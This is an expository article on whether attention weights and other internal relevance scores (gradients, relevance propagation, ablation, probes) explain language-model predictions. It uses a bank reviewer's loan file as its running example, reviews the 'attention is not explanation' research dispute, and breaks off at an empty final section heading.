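# Using Attention and Other Internal Relevance Signals Without Knowing Why a Model Produces Them

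## What attention weights and other internal relevance scores measure

An internal relevance signal is a number from inside a neural network that people use to rate how much a part of the input matters. Attention weights are the best-known kind. A language model computes them every time it runs, so anyone with access to its internals can collect them with little extra computation and shade the words of a text to show them. Other signals come from the model's gradients, from scores passed backwards through its layers, or from small classifiers trained on its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). People use these signals to decide what to read, examine or review, often without knowing why some parts of the input score high.

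Suppose a reviewer at a bank has one afternoon to review a loan file of 400 passages. A language model has processed the file and answered "yes" when asked whether the borrower broke a term of the loan. The reviewer's software scores each passage using the model's internals, and passage 212, a footnote about a lease, scores highest.

Three questions about that footnote are easy to confuse. The first is where the signal is high, which the software has already shown. The second is whether the footnote changes the output. The reviewer can check this by deleting the footnote and running the model again. If the model returns "yes" with the same probability, the footnote had no influence, however high its score. The third is why the signal is high at passage 212. The footnote may hold the evidence, its wording may happen to resemble the question, or it may contain a token that draws attention in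 any text. Answering this third question requires knowledge of the model's mechanism, which is much harder to get than a score or a second run.

Any combination of these answers is possible. For example, the footnote may be what the reviewer needed to read even though the model's answer did not depend on it.

### How an attention head computes its weights

Most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in images. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

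Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from and adding to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream.

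A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value for each. Roughly speaking, the query and key determine how well two positions match, and the value is what the head copies across when they do. To update one position, the head takes that position's query and compares it with the key of every position it can read from:

weightⱼ = softmax(q·kⱼ/√d) = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

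Here q is the query of the position being updated, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original transformer). The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions m that the head can read from. Exponentiating and dividing by the total is called softmax, and it makes the weights positive and add up to 1.

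The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of q and k were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when d is large, undivided scores would therefore be extreme and push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

Models that write text from left to right also need a mask. It sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero.

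The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and sums the results, and a final learned matrix converts that sum into a vector the head can add to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens the head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. Attention weights measure only which tokens the information comes from.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this concrete by measuring the other factor as well: the length of each value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. The weight times that length gives the size of what a token adds. Take a head that is updating the word "resigned" in a text that consists of a start-of-text marker, "auditor" and "resigned", with invented numbers:

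| Position | Score q·k/√d | Weight | Length of transformed value | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "auditor" | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| "resigned" | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The start marker gets two thirds of the attention and contributes least. "Auditor" gets a quarter and supplies most of the output. (Length is itself a rough measure, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out.)

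If the reviewer deletes the marker, softmax spreads the full weight over the other two tokens, so the weight on "auditor" rises to 0.73 and the weight on "resigned" to 0.27. Their contributions roughly triple, to 2.19 and 0.27. If the reviewer instead keeps the marker and sets its value vector to zero, the output moves by only 0.07. So a token that adds almost nothing directly can still affect the output a good deal by taking up attention weight, and its measured influence depends on whether the reviewer deletes it or zeroes its value vector.

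The pattern in the table also appears in a real model, BERT, an early transformer from Google. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, drew large weights but had short value vectors. The two quantities had a rank correlation of −0.69, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while the attention weights hardly tracked word frequency, with a correlation of 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through vector length, which a map of attention weights does not show.

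### Attention sinks

The start marker in the example receives a large share of the attention, which is typical. In GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model, the first token receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the start marker receives almost 80% for a typical prompt in Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

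Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced them to softmax. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1 even when no position matches the query well, so the surplus weight must go somewhere. The first tokens are visible from every later position, so they are the easiest place for the model to learn to put it.

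Xiao and colleagues tested whether the content of these tokens mattered by having Llama-2-13B process a 65,000-token book with a memory of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 5.40 when the memory kept the book's first four tokens and 5,158 when it did not. When four line breaks replaced those tokens, perplexity was 5.60, which suggests that the model needed some tokens at the start but that their content hardly mattered.

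Barbero and colleagues argue that training produces this pattern because it protects the model from over-mixing. Attention blends information between positions, and with enough layers or a long enough text, the vectors would become so similar that each held little information of its own. A head that puts its weight on a token with a short value vector leaves the other vectors nearly unchanged. They point to a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker. In their example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens.

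In image transformers, only some sinks are idle in this way, so one cannot simply ignore them all, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. Some sinks have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and the head that attends to them does next to nothing. Others have value vectors of ordinary length, and the head uses them to send the same vector to many positions. Both kinds produce the same bright stripe in an attention map, so one cannot tell them apart from the weights alone.

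Their interventions on the idle sinks also match the arithmetic of the three-token example. Setting an idle sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final vectors, but removing the attention to it was disruptive.

Blanking out the first token is not enough either, because weaker attention sinks also form at other tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which covers 11 model families, reports that these sinks form mostly in middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

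The strength of a sink also depends on the architecture. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each head, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 that can shrink the head's output directly. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. If a reviewer shades the loan file by raw attention, the opening token could therefore dominate the shading with one model but not with another, even when both models give the same answer.

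### From millions of weights to one score per passage

The reviewer wants one number per passage, but a transformer produces many more. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head assigns each token a weight for every token in the text, including itself. For a text of 128 tokens, that is about 2.4 million weights. Any heat map of "the model's attention" therefore depends on how someone selected or combined them.

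The simplest choice is to average the last layer's heads and read the weights at the position from which the model produces its answer. But the vectors mix from the first layer onward, so by the last layer the vector at position 40 holds information from many tokens, and a high weight on that position is no longer a weight on the 40th word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) address this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

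Another choice is to average over all layers and heads, which treats every head as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example where that looks wrong. They asked a model for the shortest field goal one kicker made, based on a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 had high weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two other heads had high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report, and an average blends all of these weights.

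Token weights must also be combined into a score for each passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum the weights over the tokens of a passage and average over the tokens of the answer. A sum favours long passages because they have more tokens. Dividing by length instead favours short passages with one high-weight token. Neither method is wrong, but they can rank the 400 passages differently.

Abnar and Zuidema's own proposal, attention rollout, tries to trace attention back through all the layers to the original tokens. For each layer, it averages the heads into one matrix A, whose row i holds the weights that position i gives to every position. It then mixes in the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream carrying each vector forward unchanged:

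Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

Multiplying these matrices, from the last layer down to the first, estimates how much of each final vector comes from each input token.

A two-token text illustrates the multiplication. Suppose that in every layer the second token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the mask lets the first token attend only to itself. After mixing in the identity matrix, the second token's row is 0.4 and 0.6. The second token's share of its own final vector is then 0.6 after one layer, 0.36 after two and about 0.05 after six, so rollout attributes 95% to the first token. Much of that comes from the mask. Abnar and Zuidema developed the method on models without one, and they warn that in left-to-right models it will favour early tokens unless one corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to. An attention sink at the first token would increase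 this bias.

Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward parts, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. It doesn't depend on which output is being explained, either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates a patch's contribution regardless of which class the model scores highest, so in the loan file "yes" and "no" would have the same map.

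Recent users of attention rollout tend to be careful about what they say it measures. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "influence" as the propagation that rollout encodes, not the exact evolution of the model's hidden states. This is narrower than what a reviewer would assume "influence" means, which is how the answer changes when a passage is removed.

### Signals other than attention

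Gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used them to make saliency maps of images, taking the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a large value marks a pixel where the least change affects the score most. For text, the derivative is with respect to the token's vector. Gradient scores have a known weakness called saturation. Where the output has levelled off, every gradient is close to zero, even if deleting a whole sentence would flip the answer. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, describe a common remedy called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank baseline input to the real one. The resulting scores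 sum to the difference in output between the two inputs, so they depend on the choice of baseline.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposes relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output score. Each unit in the network divides its relevance among the units that fed it, typically in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores on the inputs add up to the output. The scores also have a sign. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to text, it indicates whether a part of the input is evidence for or against a classification. A drawback of dividing relevance this way is that the scores can depend on how the network arranges its computation. In an example from You and colleagues, a rule splits relevance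 equally at each multiplication in the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), although the function is the same.

Leave-one-out ablation doesn't use the model's internals. It removes one part of the input, runs the model again and takes the difference, f(x) − f(x without i), where f is the output score and i is the part removed. In the product above, setting any factor to zero reduces the result from 24 to zero, so each factor scores 24 under either arrangement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence this way, as the effect of removal on what the model generates, and the other scores often serve as approximations of it that take less computation. Ablation needs one extra run per part, which means 400 for the loan file. It also has its own limitations. The shortened text may be unlike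 anything the model normally handles. And if two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so both score zero even though the answer depends on the pair.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a passage describes a missed payment. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and using it to select cases for review requires a threshold. Unlike the other scores, a probe's output does not start from the model's answer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, argues that the method's main limitation is that a successful probe shows a correlation between the activations and the property, but not whether the model uses that information in its predictions. Belinkov also describes work in which probes could recover a property even from models whose training task did not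 require them to learn it. A probe for missed payments could therefore help a reviewer find them in a file without showing why the model said "yes".

### Faithful, plausible, recall and precision

A relevance score becomes an explanation when someone presents it as the reason for an output, and it can then be judged by two standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, which in practice means what the output depends on. They call it plausible if people find it convincing. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found. Whether attention weights are faithful explanations has been disputed since 2019, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues,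 2022) introduces the large literature on the question.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous when someone relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answer, but users still do better with them because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg use this example to warn against inferring faithfulness from users' performance. It also shows that a signal can be useful without being faithful, as long as it reliably correlates with something the user cares about.

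Recall and precision measure that kind of usefulness for a filter. Recall is the share of the items sought that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that were sought. Suppose 10 of the 400 passages in the loan file bear on the breach, and the reviewer reads the 40 with the highest scores and finds 8 of the 10. Recall is 80% and precision is 20%. Forty passages picked at random would contain one of the 10 on average. Flagging the whole file would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 2.5%, and the reviewer would have to read all 400 passages.

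You can calculate both figures without knowing why the signal was high at those eight passages or whether the model's answer depended on them. But you need to know which ten passages were the right ones, and for a new file that usually means reading all 400.

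## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction

Researchers began to read attention weights as explanations because the models they already used computed them anyway. An early neural translation system weighted every source word as it produced each translated word, and it often gave the most weight to the word it was translating, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) recount in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Others then shaded the words in film reviews and medical notes by attention weight and took the darkest words to be the reasons for a classification.

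Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed their tests and their conclusion. Both teams worked mostly with small recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language work. Their measurements are therefore of historical interest, but people still use their arguments to attack or defend attention heat maps.

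### The classifier at the centre of the dispute

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. The kind in this dispute, a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), reads in both directions, so its vector hₜ for word t also holds information about the surrounding words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector for "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good".

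A single attention layer gives each vector a weight αₜ, and the classifier averages the vectors using these weights. For a yes-or-no task it computes

z = θ·(Σ αₜhₜ) = Σ αₜsₜ, with sₜ = θ·hₜ

and converts z into a probability of "yes", which is above one half when z is positive. Here θ is a learned vector, and sₜ is the value z would take if all the attention were on word t.

A little algebra shows when a heavily weighted word matters. Suppose someone sets αₜ to zero, leaves the vectors as they are, and scales up the other weights so that they add up to 1 again. If z′ is the new score, the change is

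z − z′ = αₜ(sₜ − z)/(1 − αₜ)

A large attention weight increases the effect of removing a word only if the word's score sₜ differs from the average z. If the BiLSTM has encoded the same overall information in all its vectors, the scores are all similar, and removing even a word with 60% of the attention barely changes the prediction.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained models to judge film reviews, sort news stories and forum posts by topic, spot tweets about harmful drug reactions, and detect diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. Other models answered questions about short stories and news articles or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length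 ranged from 8 to about 2,200 tokens across the datasets.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others, one by gradient and one by leave-one-out ablation. The gradients were computed with the attention weights held fixed. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on roughly two pairs in three, compared with one in two by chance.

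These are the average correlations with attention for some of the tasks. Where a task has two figures, they are the lowest and highest among its classes.

| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
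| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The averaging encoder converts each word into a vector independently of its neighbours. With this encoder, attention weights correlated more strongly with gradients on every task than they did with the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM weakens the correlation because it lets every word influence every vector, while the heat map still assigns each vector's weight to a single word.

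Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words lowers Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace conceded this but noted that gradients and leave-one-out suffer from the same noise, yet still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. The gap was more than 0.2 on average, with sentence inference the only exception. They could not rule out that all three measures agree on the top few words, which are the ones a reader of a heat map looks at.

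Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing. Neely and colleagues (2021), whose work Bibal and colleagues review in their survey of the dispute, later objected. They compared several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them, so they rejected agreement between methods as a criterion. Their objection weakens the comparison with gradients more than the comparison with leave-one-out, which directly measures what happens when someone deletes a word. Attention has a correlation of about 0.3 with that effect, so it is a weak guide to it.

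### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next kept a text's vectors fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. The model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

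Jain and Wallace got a different result on the diabetes task, which they regarded as an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a great deal. They attributed this to a few words that almost determine the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply if attention moves away from them.

They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, allowing a change of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. To measure the difference between two sets of weights, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

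JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), with m = (α + β)/2

KL(α‖m) stands for Σ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ). The divergence is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. If two sets share half their weight and put the rest on different words, the divergence is 0.35.

For many texts, the search found attention weights that differed from the original ones by close to the maximum possible amount. In the film review, the original attention focused on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The search moved it to "was", but the predicted probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights "waste" is misleading.

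The formula for z shows how this can happen. If both positions have a score of −4.6, putting all the attention on either gives a probability of 0.01. The vector at "was" can have this score if the BiLSTM has copied information from "waste" into it. In that case the model still relies on "waste", but it can get the information from either position.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the search for alternative weights was bound to succeed. A yes-or-no classifier's output depends on a single number, while an average IMDb review has 179 words and so 179 weights to adjust. Many combinations of weights produce the same average. Finding a second set therefore does not rule out the first as an explanation, and they described attention as "an explanation; not the explanation".

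They also objected that a trained component computes the attention weights, and that the rest of the network learned to work with that component. Jain and Wallace overwrote its output by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention component might assign the altered weights a low probability.

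Jain answered in a blog post, which Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarise in their talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* He agreed that several causes can be valid at once, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He also agreed that researchers should examine the whole attention component instead of a single heat map, but asked why they then publish heat maps of a few examples.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

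Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated the work on six of the classification tasks, adding controls they thought were missing. To test whether the models needed attention, they trained versions that gave every word the same weight. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Replacing learned weights with equal ones lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia task. The drops were smaller on AG News, from 0.964 to 0.960, and on 20 Newsgroups, from 0.942 to 0.934.

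They dropped both news tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes some of the most striking evidence against attention, since 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations in the table above. But the correlations for film reviews and discharge summaries remain, and they are also modest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, using eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed much the same on SST, a set of short film-review sentences. They varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

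This result can also count against attention. If equally good models highlight different words in the same summary, a doctor who wants to know which words led to the prediction gets an answer that depends on which model is used. Jain and Wiegreffe's later talk lists high variance between runs as a possible reason not to treat the weights as faithful.

The third test replaced the hand-altered weights with those of a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary to copy the original model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, by minimising

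TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ·KL(αₐ‖αᵦ)

The subscripts a and b stand for the adversary and the original (base) model, and ŷ is the prediction. TVD, the total variation distance, is the change in the probability of "yes" for a yes-or-no task. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for attention weights that differ from the base model's. The adversary had to work across the whole dataset, so it could not pick convenient weights for each text.

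It largely succeeded on IMDb. At an average divergence of 0.405, its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014, and its F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. At a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, F1 was still 0.905. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower F1, but at 0.646 F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but that the text-by-text search had made it look considerably easier than it is.

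A trained adversary is a second model, so it may reach the same answers as the original through a different computation. Each model's attention weights could then correctly describe its own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose analysis Bibal and colleagues summarise, trace the dispute to assumptions about whether the same answers imply the same computation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's account, Jain and Wallace compared different explanations of similar decisions, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on an assumption about whole models.

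For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. These are the resulting F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
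| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned itself. On both film-review tasks, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. Anaemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few indicative words in the positive cases that kept the adversary from moving its attention as far as it did on other tasks.

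This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, since a different model can use them to identify which words carry information about the label. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative about diabetes in general even if the BiLSTM's answer did not depend on it.

### Removing the most attended items first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) worked independently of Jain and Wallace and used a less demanding test. They tested whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, but did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models computed attention over all the words of a text, while others computed it over the words in each sentence and then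 over the sentences.

Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the formula for z − z′. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a randomly chosen item. Where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. This supports the common reading of attention, that items with higher weights matter more to the output. But in most texts, removing the top item did not change the predicted class, and even when its weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

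They then removed items from the top of a ranking down until the predicted class changed. A ranking that identifies the important items should need few removals. Ranking by attention needed fewer than a random order, and ranking by gradient usually needed fewer still. The gradient here is the derivative of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. Serrano and Smith had 16 models with an encoder, which mixes information between neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer. For every one of these models, gradients needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. For ten of them, gradients needed fewer removals on more than half the texts.

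Part of this advantage may come from how the gradient ranking treats items that count against the predicted class. Such an item can have a high attention weight, but removing it strengthens the prediction. The gradient ranking puts these items last.

The encoder made a large difference, as it had for Jain and Wallace. In models without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and changing the class took far fewer removals. In models that ran a recurrent encoder over a whole text of hundreds of words, changing the class often took removals for a large fraction of the words, whichever ranking Serrano and Smith used. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. They tested only text classification and the final attention layer, and they warned that the multi-headed attention of transformers might behave differently.

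### An attention weight has no sign

Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a weight cannot show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it. In the small classifier, removing a word lowers z only if sₜ is above the average, and αₜ does not show whether it is.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They took the token or image region with the largest score x*, in absolute value, removed it, and computed the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction ŷ:

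ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

Removing a part with a positive score should lower the model's confidence, so ΔC should be positive too. A case counted as a violation whenever the score and ΔC had opposite signs. For raw attention, that means any case where removing the most attended part made the model more confident.

One example is a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified it as negative, but its attention weights were positive for both phrases, as if both had contributed to that prediction.

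Liu and colleagues tested nine scoring methods on nine datasets. In the table below, the single-layer models are recurrent and convolutional text classifiers plus two older systems that answer questions about images. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, also answer questions about images.

| Score | Violations, single-layer attention | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 47% |
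| Raw attention | 31% | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 42% |
| Attention × gradient | 7% | 29% |

On the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores at picking an input that supported the prediction. Multiplying attention by its gradient helped in both groups. The reason is visible in the small classifier, where the derivative of z with respect to αₜ is sₜ, so the product αₜsₜ is the word's signed contribution to z. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16%, and multiplying by the full gradient reduced it to 2%.

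In two of the image models, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% but scored well on some measures of how strongly the highlighted regions affect the output. Attention weights can therefore identify influential regions without showing whether those regions raise or lower the output.

The test checks only the top-scoring item. Like any ablation, it can also give the model unfamiliar inputs, and Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing an item to reduce that problem.

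The score doesn't show whether a passage made the model's answer more or less likely, and how much this matters depends on how people use the score. Passage 212 of the loan file might describe a waiver from the lender that made "yes" less likely. A reviewer who reads the passage will see this, but a bank that cites it as the reason for the model's "yes" will be citing evidence against that answer.

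### What the two sides mean by "explanation"

More experiments cannot settle some of these disagreements, because researchers define "explanation" differently. Jain and Wallace assumed that an explanation must be faithful, and Jain later said they had not made this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that other researchers use "explanation" for any plausible reconstruction of a decision. Under that definition, the existence of alternative weights does not show that attention fails as an explanation. Testing whether it succeeds would require human judges, whom Jain and Wallace had not consulted.

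A faithful explanation can also be implausible. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's example, an AI system predicts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry, and its developers need to know that. Bibal and colleagues report that developers can train a model so that its attention hides words it relies on.

Whether an explanation has to be unique also depends on the definition of "explanation." Several answers are acceptable to someone who wants to know which words would be enough to justify a prediction, but not to someone who wants to know which words the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that for the second purpose, it is a problem if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction.

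*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a given set of inputs.

By this standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter's IMDb adversary is close to behaviourally faithful to the original model, because their predictions hardly differ, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because its attention step is very different. The alternative weights for the film review also reproduce the model's output without reflecting how the model computed it. The original weights do reflect one step, since the model computed them. But they leave out the vectors, so a reader who takes a darkly shaded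 word as the cause of the prediction is assuming something about what those vectors contain.

According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) went further and argued that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because one cannot isolate their link to the output from the rest of the network. If so, overwriting the weights cannot settle the dispute for either side.

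Bastings and Filippova thought both sides had skipped a more practical question, which was whether to use attention at all. They observed that both sides mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the person asking was usually a model's developer. They saw no compelling reason to use attention for that purpose. Gradient and ablation methods directly address which words mattered and follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one step of it. Gradients usually need only one additional backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova accepted that attention might still suit other users with other goals. Bibal and colleagues replied that it would be useful if something the model already learns for performance could also explain the model, without an extra tool.

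The wider field has not settled on a definition either. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

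### What the experiments could settle

The remaining disagreements are empirical ones about whether a task needs attention, how far the weights can move before the predictions change, and how well the weights predict the effect of a removal. The two sides ended up close together on these questions. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe noted that both teams had found alternative weights, with varying success, and agreed that how useful attention is as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) adds that neither position has definitive theoretical support and that both rest mainly on experiments.

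The type of task may explain some of the variation. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that changing the weights does much more damage when a model relates two texts, as in translation or sentence inference, than when it classifies a single text. Jain and Wallace's figures fit this only in part. Their correlation between attention and leave-one-out was among the highest for sentence inference, at 0.43 to 0.44, but only 0.16 for questions about news articles, which also involve two texts.

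The dispute is harder to settle for transformers because a heat map has to combine weights from many layers and heads. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe thought attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs but was still important for understanding how transformers work. Later tests on transformers have measured directly whether the inputs with high scores are influential.

Others still defend attention as an explanation, but in a modified form. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against it are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which keeps only the components of the attention weights that affect the output. For example, if two positions hold identical vectors, how the weight is split between them has no effect. They report that efficient attention gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions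 for predicting the output in language tasks that depend on context. Their defence covers these filtered weights, not the raw weights that most heat maps show.

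## The case for using a reliable signal without an explanation

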